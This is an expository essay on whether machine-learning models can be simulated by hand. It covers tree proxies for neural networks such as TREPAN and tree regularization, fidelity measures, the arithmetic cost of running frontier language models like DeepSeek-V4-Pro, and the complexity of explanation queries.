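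The evidence on catching errors is more mixed. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that adding uninformative material to an explanation, such as facts about the training data and overall accuracy, made people trust a severely biased model more and notice the bias less. That fits the idea that extra information can make people scrutinize a model less. However, the added material contained nothing about how the model worked, so nobody in that study could have run it.

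In a preliminary study of 42 people, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 2026) trained an additive model for bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it had visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants saw the model's charts and practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, with feedback after each one. On new cases without feedback, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When they were asked to pick the range of values where the model went wrong, they were right 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

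These participants had heard in advance that the model was imperfect and had then watched it fail, so they had much more reason to look for faults than the people pricing apartments. The study is similar in that way to the apartment experiment with the red warning, where seeing the weights did no harm. But all 42 participants saw the charts, and anyone who had cycled in strong wind could have corrected the model's mistake about wind without them. A comparison group with the same practice and feedback but no charts would show how much of the improvement came from the charts.

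## Neural networks trained to behave like small decision trees

In the worksheet study, people ran small decision trees far more reliably than tiny neural networks. Some researchers have tried to combine the two by keeping a network for its accuracy and giving people a small tree that imitates it. An algorithm fits this tree, called a proxy, to the network's predictions instead of to actual outcomes. The proxy's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same prediction as the network.

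### Extracting a tree from a finished network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a well-known early method. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as it works down the tree, because each question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that fit the path so far and labelling them with the network's predictions. In the paper's tests, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

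TREPAN's questions can also take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?" One question of this kind can test whether at least 10 of 20 risk factors are present, while a tree that asks about one factor at a time would need hundreds of thousands of end points. The person running the tree still has to check the conditions one by one.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with the networks it imitated and with C4.5, a standard algorithm that fits trees directly to the data.

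| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA regions that start a gene's activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees had at most 15 questions. They were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's trees on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. On the protein-coding data, C4.5's trees had 155 questions on average and TREPAN's had 10.

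TREPAN does not change the network, however, and a network trained only for accuracy may have no small tree that matches it closely.

### Adding path length to the training loss

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, changed the training instead. Many different networks can be about equally accurate on the same task, so they tried to steer training toward one that a small tree can imitate. They call the method tree regularization, and in outline it works like this:

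1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks for each example, and take the average.
4. Add this average path length to the training loss as a penalty, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.
5. Repeat with the new weights.

The network's objective is

minimise over W: Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷ(xₙ, W)) + λ·Ω(W)

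- W is the list of all the network's weights.
- xₙ is the input for example n, and yₙ is the true outcome.
- ŷ(xₙ, W) is the network's prediction.
- Ω(W) is the average path length of the proxy tree.
- λ is the price of one extra question on the average path.

Suppose λ is 2. A network with a loss of 100 and a path length of 12 has a total of 100 + 2 × 12 = 124. Another with a loss of 110 and a path length of 5 has a total of 110 + 2 × 5 = 120, so the second is better by this objective despite its higher loss.

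Wu and colleagues chose average path length because it counts the steps a person needs for a typical prediction. Counting all the questions in the tree could give a different ranking. For example, a tree's first question might settle 90 of every 100 cases and send the other ten to a full tree of depth 5. The whole tree contains 32 questions, but its average path is 0.9×1 + 0.1×6 = 1.5 questions. A penalty on size would favour a full tree of depth 3, which contains 7 questions, even though each prediction would take 3 questions, twice the first tree's average.

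An inspector who has to check every branch would still prefer the tree with 7 questions. The average can also be low even when some paths are very long, if few people follow them.

### A second network to estimate path length

Networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Tree fitting doesn't provide this information, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves every yes-or-no prediction, and therefore the proxy tree and its path length, unchanged. Occasionally a prediction flips and the path length jumps.

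Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate path length from the first network's weights. Its output changes smoothly as the weights change, so it has a gradient. The estimator's own objective is

minimise over ξ: Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ, ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

- Wⱼ is one complete set of weights for the main network.
- Ω(Wⱼ) is the true path length for those weights, found by fitting a tree.
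- Ω̂(Wⱼ, ξ) is the estimate.
- ξ is the list of the estimator's own weights.
- ε sets the strength of a small penalty that keeps those weights from growing too large.

The main network then trains with Ω̂ in place of Ω. If the estimate is wrong, training may change the weights in ways that don't shorten the tree.

The estimator had 25 middle units and typically learned from 50 pairs of weights and path lengths on artificial tasks, or 100 on real ones. Most pairs came from the main network's recent training steps. The researchers added pairs from random weights and from separate training runs without the penalty, and they dropped old pairs as the main network changed. An estimator with 100 units tracked the true path length very well for a short time and then became much less accurate. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues,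 2019), a longer version of the paper, also reports tests of search methods that need no gradient, which were either far too slow or got stuck on poor solutions.

### The parabola

The simplest demonstration uses points in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. A point is positive if it lies above the curve y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4 and negative if it lies below. For example, the curve is at 0.4 when x is 0.5, so the point (0.5, 0.7) is positive. Wu and colleagues drew 500 points, flipped 10% of the labels near the curve, and held out 30% for testing.

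The network was deliberately far too large for the task, with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units. It has 11,421 parameters, and one prediction takes 11,210 multiplications. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost 16 hours.

A small tree can do much of the same job. This one is invented, but it has the kind of boundary that tree regularization produces:

- Is y above 0.55? If not, the point is negative.
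- If so, is x above 0.25? If not, the point is negative.
- If so, is x below 0.75? A yes means positive and a no means negative.

The tree replaces the curve with a box and labels about 92% of the square correctly. If the points are spread evenly, 55% of them need one question, 11% need two and 34% need three, for an average path length of 1.8.

Wu and colleagues compared their penalty, tree regularization, with L1 and L2, two common penalties on the size of the weights. When the average path length was below 5, tree regularization gave a higher AUC than either. Strong L1 and L2 penalties turned the boundary into a nearly straight line, which fits a parabola badly. A straight line can also be hard for a tree to imitate, because each question compares one input with a cut-off, so the tree can only approximate a sloping line with steps. In their speech task, even a plain logistic regression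 with 27 parameters needed a proxy tree with an average path of 23 questions.

Another artificial task used 14 yes-or-no inputs, half of them pure noise, and a known rule. The answer was yes when the first input was on and a hidden process was in a particular state. With a strong penalty, the proxy tree checked whether the first input was on and used two other inputs to infer the hidden state, which is consistent with the rule.

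### Sepsis, HIV and speech

The real tasks involve sequences, so Wu and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it predicted five outcomes from 35 measurements taken each hour. For HIV, it predicted 15 outcomes from 40 measurements taken at each visit. For speech, it had to recognise stop consonants such as "b" and "g" from 26 acoustic measurements.

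| Task | Data | Average path length | AUC gain over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 11,786 patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV: low count of immune cells | 53,236 patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV: poor adherence to treatment | the same patients | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech | 6,303 recordings | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

(The paper gives the sepsis test set as 294 patients, but 2,947 remain after subtracting the training and validation sets, so a digit is probably missing.)

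Standalone trees, trained directly on the true outcomes, usually did worse at the same path lengths. The detailed results in the paper's appendix are more mixed. Each cell below shows the AUC, followed by the path length. For sepsis and HIV, the path length is a total across several outcomes.

| Model | Sepsis: need for ventilation | HIV: death | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone tree | 0.851 / 76 | 0.760 / 62 | 0.867 / 59 |
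| GRU without the tree penalty | 0.878 / 94 | 0.822 / 67 | 0.962 / 69 |
| GRU, weak penalty (λ = 70, 70, 10) | 0.881 / 61 | 0.821 / 69 | 0.929 / 47 |
| GRU, medium penalty (λ = 2,000, 2,000, 500) | 0.834 / 48 | 0.817 / 50 | 0.900 / 28 |
| GRU, strong penalty (λ = 5,000, 5,000, 1,000) | 0.675 / 26 | 0.758 / 24 | 0.708 / 17 |

On the HIV and speech tasks, the GRU with a medium penalty had a higher AUC and a shorter path than this standalone tree. On the sepsis task, the GRU with a weak penalty also beat the tree on both measures, but with a medium penalty it had a shorter path but a lower AUC than the tree. A strong penalty made the networks much less accurate.

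Both tables list the network's AUC alongside the path length of its proxy tree. A person who runs the proxy by hand gets the tree's prediction, and Wu and colleagues do not report the trees' own AUC, so the tables can't show how well that person would predict outcomes.

The paper describes trees with average paths of up to 25 questions as small enough to run by hand. That is reasonable for one prediction, which would take about two minutes. But the speech recordings average 614 time steps, and each step needs its own prediction. At 28 questions per step, a person would have to answer about 17,000 questions to process one recording, which would take roughly a day.

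Wu and colleagues also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, which tracks the probabilities of a fixed number of hidden states. On the ventilation task, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, compared with 60 for a GRU alone. However, the path length covers only the GRU. A person would also have to update the hidden states' probabilities at every step, which can take about 2,500 multiplications with 50 states.

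Training time depends on how often the estimator is retrained. One pass through the speech data took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization when the estimator was updated, compared with 2,116 seconds for a GRU with an L2 penalty. Updating the estimator only every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds. The paper describes tree regularization as taking less than twice as long as L2, but on the sepsis data a pass with an update took about 2.5 times as long as one for an ordinary GRU.

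### What the clinicians noticed

Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a specialist. He thought the ventilation tree was sensible because it used breathing rate, oxygen supply and blood gases, which all relate to breathing. The tree for death in hospital looked stranger. It predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it, which led to ideas about what unrecorded factors might have affected the data.

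The tree for poor adherence to HIV treatment relied heavily on the initial amount of virus in the blood and the number of earlier treatments. Clinical collaborators confirmed that both are useful predictors. Patients with more virus often need several drugs, and complicated treatments are harder to follow.

These comments show that specialists can read the trees and find things to question, which would be much harder with 41,400 weights. But the strange branches could exist only in the proxy. Fidelity was lowest for death in hospital, so a doctor would need to check the network's own predictions for those young patients before concluding that it had learned the same pattern.

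### The proxy is simulatable, but the network is not

Fidelity ranged from 0.81 for death in hospital among sepsis patients to 0.93 for several other outcomes, including death among HIV patients. At 0.81, a doctor who ran the tree without error for 1,000 patients would disagree with the network on about 190 of them.

Lipton's test requires a person to reach the model's own prediction, so the proxy tree passes and the network does not. The person also loses a way to catch mistakes. When someone runs a model by hand, an answer that differs from the computer's means they have made a mistake, but here it could also mean that the tree and the network disagree. Simulatability can also mean predicting a model's outputs from an explanation. In that sense, the tree's fidelity is the score of someone who follows it perfectly.

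The trees and the GRU may disagree partly because the GRU can use everything that has happened to a patient so far, while the published trees seem to use only the current measurements. The minimum size of each group at the bottom of the tree also matters. For the medical tasks it was 1,000 examples, so the tree could not give a rare kind of case its own branch.

In the longer paper, Wu and colleagues reply that a fidelity of 1 would in some sense be undesirable, because they want the network to disagree with the tree on difficult cases that a small tree would get wrong. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) adds that users can raise fidelity toward 1 with a stronger penalty if they accept lower accuracy.

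That is a good reason to keep the network, but it weakens the case for calling the network simulatable. If the reply is right, the tree fails to explain the difficult cases for which someone chose a network. The reply also assumes that the network is usually right when it and the tree disagree. The researchers could have tested this by comparing both with the true outcomes in those cases.

A hospital could limit the problem by having the computer run both models, show the tree's path when they agree, and warn the doctor when they don't. For 81–93% of predictions, the doctor would then have a short calculation that gives the same answer as the network, though it would not be the calculation the network performed.

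High fidelity can also be misleading when one prediction is much more common than the other. Suppose a network predicts death for 70 of 1,000 patients. A tree with no splits that always predicts survival agrees with the network on the other 930, so its fidelity is 0.93 even though it misses all 70 predicted deaths.

If a network predicts yes and no equally often, a tree that always gives the same answer would have a fidelity of only 0.50. A fidelity of 0.81 on a balanced outcome may therefore be more impressive than 0.93 on a rare one. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each network predicted yes, so their fidelity figures can't be compared fairly across outcomes. Reporting fidelity separately for the network's yes and no predictions would fix this.

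### Why not deploy the tree?

If people are going to run the tree anyway, a hospital could discard the network and use the tree for every decision. People would then be running the actual model, and there would be no disagreements between the tree and the network.

It is unclear how much less accurate the tree would be than the network. A fidelity of 0.81 means the two disagree on 19% of cases, and when they disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right. The tree's accuracy could therefore be anything from 19 percentage points below the network's to 19 points above it. Craven and Shavlik did measure their trees against the true outcomes, and the trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 points less accurate than the networks.

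A proxy can also be less accurate than an equally simple model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, fitted a linear proxy to it, and trained a second linear model directly on the data. He measured performance with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for. The proxy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The linear model trained directly on the data accounted for 78% of the variation in actual costs, and the network accounted for 87%.

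In Craven and Shavlik's tests, by contrast, trees learned from the network were better than trees learned from the data. TREPAN could create extra examples, which probably helped a great deal on the heart dataset, which had only 303 patients. Eshbaugh's result comes from a linear proxy on one dataset, so it doesn't show that tree proxies usually do worse. It makes sense to train one simple model from the network and another directly from the data, then test both on new cases. The model trained directly from the data should be a strong one, such as an optimal tree, whereas Wu and colleagues used ordinary greedy trees.

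Eshbaugh also showed that a proxy's fidelity to a network can stay the same while which of the two is more accurate changes. He trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas of California. A linear proxy was less accurate than the network in those areas but more accurate in the richest ones, with nearly identical fidelity in both.

### One tree for each region

A single small tree may be too simple to imitate a network on every input. Regional tree regularization divides the inputs into regions that experts already recognise and fits a separate proxy tree in each. In intensive care, for example, the regions might be surgical, medical and cardiac units. A doctor identifies the patient's unit and then runs only the tree for that unit.

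Wu and colleagues found that penalizing the sum of the regions' average path lengths oversimplifies some regions. Suppose one region has an average path length of 2 and another has 8. Cutting the first to 0 lowers the sum by 2, and so does cutting the second to 6. If the first region has few patients, giving them all the same prediction may add little to the total loss, so training can do that and leave the complicated region unchanged.

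They instead penalise only the region with the longest average path. In the example, the penalty is 8, and simplifying the first region does nothing to reduce it. Training has to simplify the second region to lower the penalty, and the first can keep its two useful questions. (The paper calls this an L0 penalty, but a maximum is usually known as the L∞ norm.)

Penalising one region at a time made training slow. Two regions would alternate, each growing more complex as accuracy improved and then simpler once it was penalised. On some datasets, training took about 900 passes, nine times as many as with other penalties. A function called SparseMax solved this by spreading the penalty over the few most complex regions. For regions with path lengths of 8, 7.6 and 3, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

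Each region needs its own estimator, so the researchers also had to make the estimators more reliable. They pruned unnecessary branches from the trees and fixed the random choices in tree fitting, so that the same network always gave the same path length. They also created new training pairs by blending recent sets of weights, which cut the estimators' average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. They acknowledged that the original method was unreliable because repeated runs often reached different solutions. The 2017 paper had described the trees as stable when the penalty was strong, and reported that seven of ten runs on an artificial task gave trees with the same structure.

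One test used five rectangles side by side, three shifted down and two shifted up. Networks had to learn the pattern from 250 points, some with wrong labels.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all regions | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Worst region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
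| SparseMax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional methods had an advantage here because the researchers gave them the rectangles' locations. But on four public datasets, giving the single-tree method each example's region as an extra input didn't help. Regional regularization performed best on test data for all four, with the largest gains when the average path was only about 3 to 8 questions. It also did better than the alternatives at short path lengths on the sepsis and HIV data. With very strong penalties, its performance fell to about that of separate trees trained directly on each region.

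Fidelity ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 and averaged 0.89, so the trees still did not fully match the network after the inputs were divided into regions. Dividing the inputs did make the trees more useful to specialists. An intensive-care doctor said the regions matched the way he already grouped patients, and suggested dividing them further by whether they were on a ventilator. An HIV specialist compared a proxy with a tree trained directly on the same high-risk region, and preferred the proxy because its questions captured more of the virus's genetics, which helped him think about drug resistance. His preference is some evidence for keeping the network, but it comes from one person comparing two trees.

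### Why the method does not scale

The estimator takes every weight in the main network as input. The parabola network has 11,421 parameters, so each of the estimator's 25 units needs 11,421 input weights, or about 285,000 in total. This makes the estimator 25 times larger than the network it helps to train. The largest GRU in the HIV task has 54,700 parameters, so its estimator needs almost 1.4 million input weights. The estimator would need 25 billion for a network with a billion parameters.

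The estimator also has very few examples to learn from. Each example pairs a complete set of weights with a path length, and computing that path length requires running the network on the reference data and fitting a tree. A hundred examples from a billion-parameter network would contain 100 billion weights but only a hundred path lengths.

The order of the weights is another difficulty. If two middle units swap places along with all their connections, the network's predictions don't change, but the estimator receives a different input. The parabola network has an enormous number of equivalent orderings. The method probably works on small networks because the estimator only has to be accurate near the current weights, and it is retrained as they change. Wu and colleagues reported success with networks of hundreds of units, which they considered large enough for many healthcare problems.

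A better estimator would not make unreadable inputs easier to understand. A doctor can interpret a question such as "is the breathing rate above 30?", but "is pixel 4,812 brighter than 0.4?" means very little, and moving the object slightly in the picture could change the answer. A person could run a small tree over pixels by hand and still learn nothing useful from it. The 2017 paper leaves such inputs to future work.

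Some tasks may have no small tree that performs well, whatever the training method. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) analyzes mathematically when simple trees can approximate more complex models.

### Later methods

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, removed the estimator altogether. Their penalty is a formula that a computer can calculate directly from the weights:

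λ₁ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λₒ Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

Here Wₗ holds the weights of layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term pushes weights toward zero, so each unit depends on few inputs. A unit whose only input is "minutes late" switches on at a certain value, much like a decision tree's test of that input. The second term pushes the units in a layer to respond to different patterns in their inputs.

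Schaaf and colleagues could get tree regularization to produce usable results on only three of the eight datasets they tested. On those three, training took roughly 30 to 70 times as long as with their own method. This is a far greater slowdown than Wu and colleagues reported, perhaps because the settings and comparison differed. Tree regularization still did best on the parabola dataset, where only it combined high accuracy with short paths. Fidelity there was 0.96 both with tree regularization and with no penalty, so the penalty made the tree smaller without making it match the network more closely.

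On a set of 100,000 hospital records, the new penalty raised the proxy's fidelity from 0.81 to 0.92. When the researchers trained ten networks with the same setting but different starting points, all ten proxies agreed on only 59% of the test cases. Very short trees could also be uninformative. One tree for identifying poisonous mushrooms tested only whether the mushroom had an odour. Schaaf and colleagues preferred a tree with an average path of 6.1 questions because it showed how several features worked together.

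Another line of work uses the tree itself as the model. A soft tree, one of the designs reviewed in *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025), replaces each yes-or-no answer with a gradual one so that gradient descent can train the tree. For a train that is 4 minutes behind, the answer to "is the train more than 3 minutes behind?" might be 73% yes and 27% no. This makes the tree harder to run by hand, because a person would have to follow every branch and combine the results. A full soft tree of depth 10 requires answering all 1,023 questions, while an ordinary tree of that depth requires only 10.

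Several methods try to recover the short path. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) adds a penalty that concentrates each prediction on a few branches. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree for bridge maintenance with a complexity penalty, then converts it into an ordinary tree with hard branches and prunes it. This tree is the final model, so a person who runs it by hand reproduces the model's output exactly.

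Its questions are harder to answer by hand, though, because each compares a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off. With 20 inputs, a path of three questions could take 60 multiplications. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) addresses this kind of difficulty with a penalty that makes each question in a soft tree depend mainly on a few inputs.

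Researchers who still want a proxy can also search for a better one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that programs that find optimal trees could use a network's predictions in place of the true outcomes. They would then find the tree with the best tradeoff between fidelity and size on a given set of examples, though it could still disagree with the network on other inputs. For collections of trees, such as random forests, an exact single-tree copy always exists, but the survey notes that even checking whether a given tree is such a copy is NP-hard.

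Two methods build a network from a tree. *Editable XAI* (2026) converts a user's tree into an exactly equivalent network, with two first-layer units for each question. *TreePIN²* (2026) uses a tree to set a network's starting weights and then trains all of them. The trained network can learn to use inputs that the tree's questions ignored, so running the original tree by hand may no longer give the network's predictions.

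## Why a frontier language model cannot be run by hand

Running the parabola network once would take a person almost 16 hours. A large language model does mostly the same kind of arithmetic, but running it once would take thousands of years. Each run predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the model adds that token to the text and runs again.

The makers of frontier models, the most capable models, mostly keep their parameter counts secret, so the calculation has to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the largest in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4*, its report on the model, estimates that the bigger version, V4-Pro, trails the frontier by three to six months on reasoning tests.

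### Two operations per parameter

In a neural network layer, each weight multiplies one number, and the product is added to a running sum, so each weight requires two operations. The late-train network has eight weights besides its three constants, so running it takes eight multiplications and eight additions.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the design with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts for each token, and therefore 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. Computation depends on these active parameters, while how much knowledge the model can store depends on the total.

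With 49 billion active parameters, V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 3,100 years to produce one token.

Other recent open-weight models give similar results. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on December 1, and Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that 55 billion of Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters are active. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi's announcement. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the number of active parameters at 104.2 billion.

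| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion | 820 years |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74 billion | 2,300 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 3,100 years |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 110 billion | 3,500 years |
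| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 6,600 years |

These times cover a single token. The model also has to process every token of the question, so a person running V4-Pro on a 100-token question would need 310,000 years to reach the first token of the answer. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's chips, and a person would need about 1.4 million years to reproduce one second of that output.

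The two-operation rule also leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 when the text is a million tokens long. If V4-Pro needs at least 98 billion operations per token at that length, V3.2 must need roughly 360 billion or more, about five times the figure in the table.

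No single step is hard. DeepSeek's V4-Pro stores its experts' weights as four-bit numbers, which have 16 possible values, and multiplies them by eight-bit numbers, which have 256. A printed table with 4,096 entries would cover all of these multiplications.

A frontier model takes too many steps for a person to run by hand. In the worksheet study, people seemed to struggle with models that took more than roughly 100 operations, and V4-Pro takes about a billion times as many to produce one token. Lipton allowed "reasonable" time to vary by several orders of magnitude. If that means a factor of ten thousand, the limit rises to a million operations, and V4-Pro is still 98,000 times too long. At five seconds a step, one token would take nearly 2,000 working careers of 40 years each. A person who got 99.9% of the steps right would make 98 million mistakes.

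### Could a small model do the same job?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters can now match a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard reasoning tests. Li argues that the number of parameters needed for factual knowledge does not fall in the same way, because a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact.

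Suppose a model must reproduce the opening years of F universities, and each year could be any from 1500 to 2025, independently of the others. Picking one year out of about 500 takes roughly 9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, because nine such answers have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. There are therefore about 512 to the power F possible lists of years. The model needs a different setting of its parameters for each list, so the parameters must hold at least 9F bits in total.

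*Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts and measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in eight bits. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so models can reproduce them only by memorising them. Its models stopped memorising at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

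At those rates, storing one founding date takes between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. The made-up biographies that researchers use to test models' memory take more. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), each person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Storing a million such biographies would take about 24 million parameters at 2 bits each. If the model used all of those parameters for every token, each token would require 48 million operations, which would take a person about one working career at five seconds per operation.

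A model that takes 100 operations to run has about 50 parameters. Even at 3.6 bits each, they could hold only 180 bits, not enough for four of those biographies.

The minimum of 9F bits is a mathematical result, but the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are measurements, and better training might raise them. They cannot exceed the number of bits the computer uses to store each parameter, which is four for V4-Pro's experts. A much smaller model is therefore unlikely to hold the same knowledge unless the computer stores each parameter with more bits.

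Li tested the argument on 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, using 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about the same amount. If facts had become compressible as quickly as reasoning skills, scores for models of a given size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero.

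Li also used the scores to estimate the size of closed models. The estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but they suggest that several closed models are larger than any open-weight model in the study. Those models are unlikely to be easier to run by hand, although the test is a better measure of their total parameters than of their active ones.

### A large table can be quick to use

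The storage argument sets a minimum size for a model but no minimum number of steps. Suppose the same million biographies were printed in a directory in alphabetical order. A reader could open it in the middle, check whether the name comes earlier or later, rule out half of the pages and repeat. Twenty comparisons are enough to find anyone, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. This takes a couple of minutes, whereas running the network by hand takes a career, even though both contain the same 47.6 million bits.

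Lipton's two measures of simplicity therefore diverge here, as they do for deep decision trees. A model that stores a great many independent facts must be large overall, but that does not settle whether a person could run it in a few steps.

Mixture-of-experts models are slightly closer to the directory, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro uses 3%, which is still 49 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts. In the first few layers of V4-Pro, a fixed function of the token determines the experts, so a person could look them up in a table. Li found that total parameters predicted knowledge in mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which makes sense if many facts are stored in experts that most tokens don't use.

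Developers can also keep the facts in a database and have a small model look them up. The small model then mainly needs skills, such as interpreting a question and composing an answer. Li cites a trend of capability per parameter doubling about every 3.5 months. If it continued for almost nine years, 50 active parameters would match the capability of V4-Pro's 49 billion. The trend has to stop long before that, because 50 parameters can store only 180 bits, too few for even a basic vocabulary.

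Nobody has proved that a good language model must take billions of steps, so a design that takes very few remains possible in principle. Existing models give little reason to expect one that a person could run. Even the smallest in Li's study, with 135 million parameters, would take a person more than eight years of non-stop work per token.

### Questions that one run cannot answer

A person could instead let a computer do all of this arithmetic and ask questions about the result. For instance, someone whose loan application is rejected may want to know what change would have reversed the decision. Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is for a computer to answer four such questions.

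| Question about a prediction | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Do these particular input values settle it? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that settles it? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

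"Quick" again means quick relative to the size of the model. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but finding one may be slow. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are probably harder still.

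A small invented example shows why linear models do well. A score for late trains gives 5 points for snow, 3 if the train is already behind, 2 for engineering works and 1 for rush hour, and predicts "late" at 6 points or more. Today it is snowing and the train is behind, so the total is 8.

A computer finds the smallest change that reverses the prediction by removing the largest contribution first. Without the snow the total is 3, so one change is enough. It finds the smallest set of facts that settles the prediction by keeping the largest contributions. Snow alone guarantees only 5 points, but snow and the existing delay guarantee 8, regardless of the works and the rush hour. Both methods need only a sort and a few sums, even with thousands of inputs.

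It is harder to count how many combinations of the unknown inputs lead to a given prediction. If the railway knows only that it is snowing, seven of the eight combinations of the other three inputs lead to "late". With hundreds of inputs and arbitrary weights, no known method gets the exact count quickly. If the weights are small whole numbers, a quicker method is to tally how many combinations reach each total, updating the tally one input at a time. Risk scores such as 2HELPS2B use small whole-number weights, which make both addition and counting easier. For other linear models, a computer can quickly approximate the count closely, but under standard assumptions it can't do this for all neural networks.

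A computer finds the smallest change that reverses a decision tree's prediction by working up from the end points. An end point with the opposite prediction needs no changes. At each question, the computer compares the number of changes needed if the actual answer is kept with the number needed on the other branch plus one, and passes the smaller number up. This takes a single pass through the tree.

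The smallest set of facts that settles a prediction is hard to find, even for an ordinary decision tree. Removing unneeded conditions from a path is easy, and it reduced the explanation for the 20-year-old woman to her criminal record. But that method stops when it can't remove any more conditions, even though a smaller set may exist.

Finding the fewest input changes that flip a neural network's output can be hard because its units can act as logic gates. If the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) swaps the two values, which is "not", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is "and". Stacking such units produces a network that can check the solution to any logical puzzle. For example, a network could output yes only for a correctly completed sudoku. Running it on a completed grid is easy, but finding the fewest changes to a rejected grid that would make it output yes requires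 solving the sudoku.

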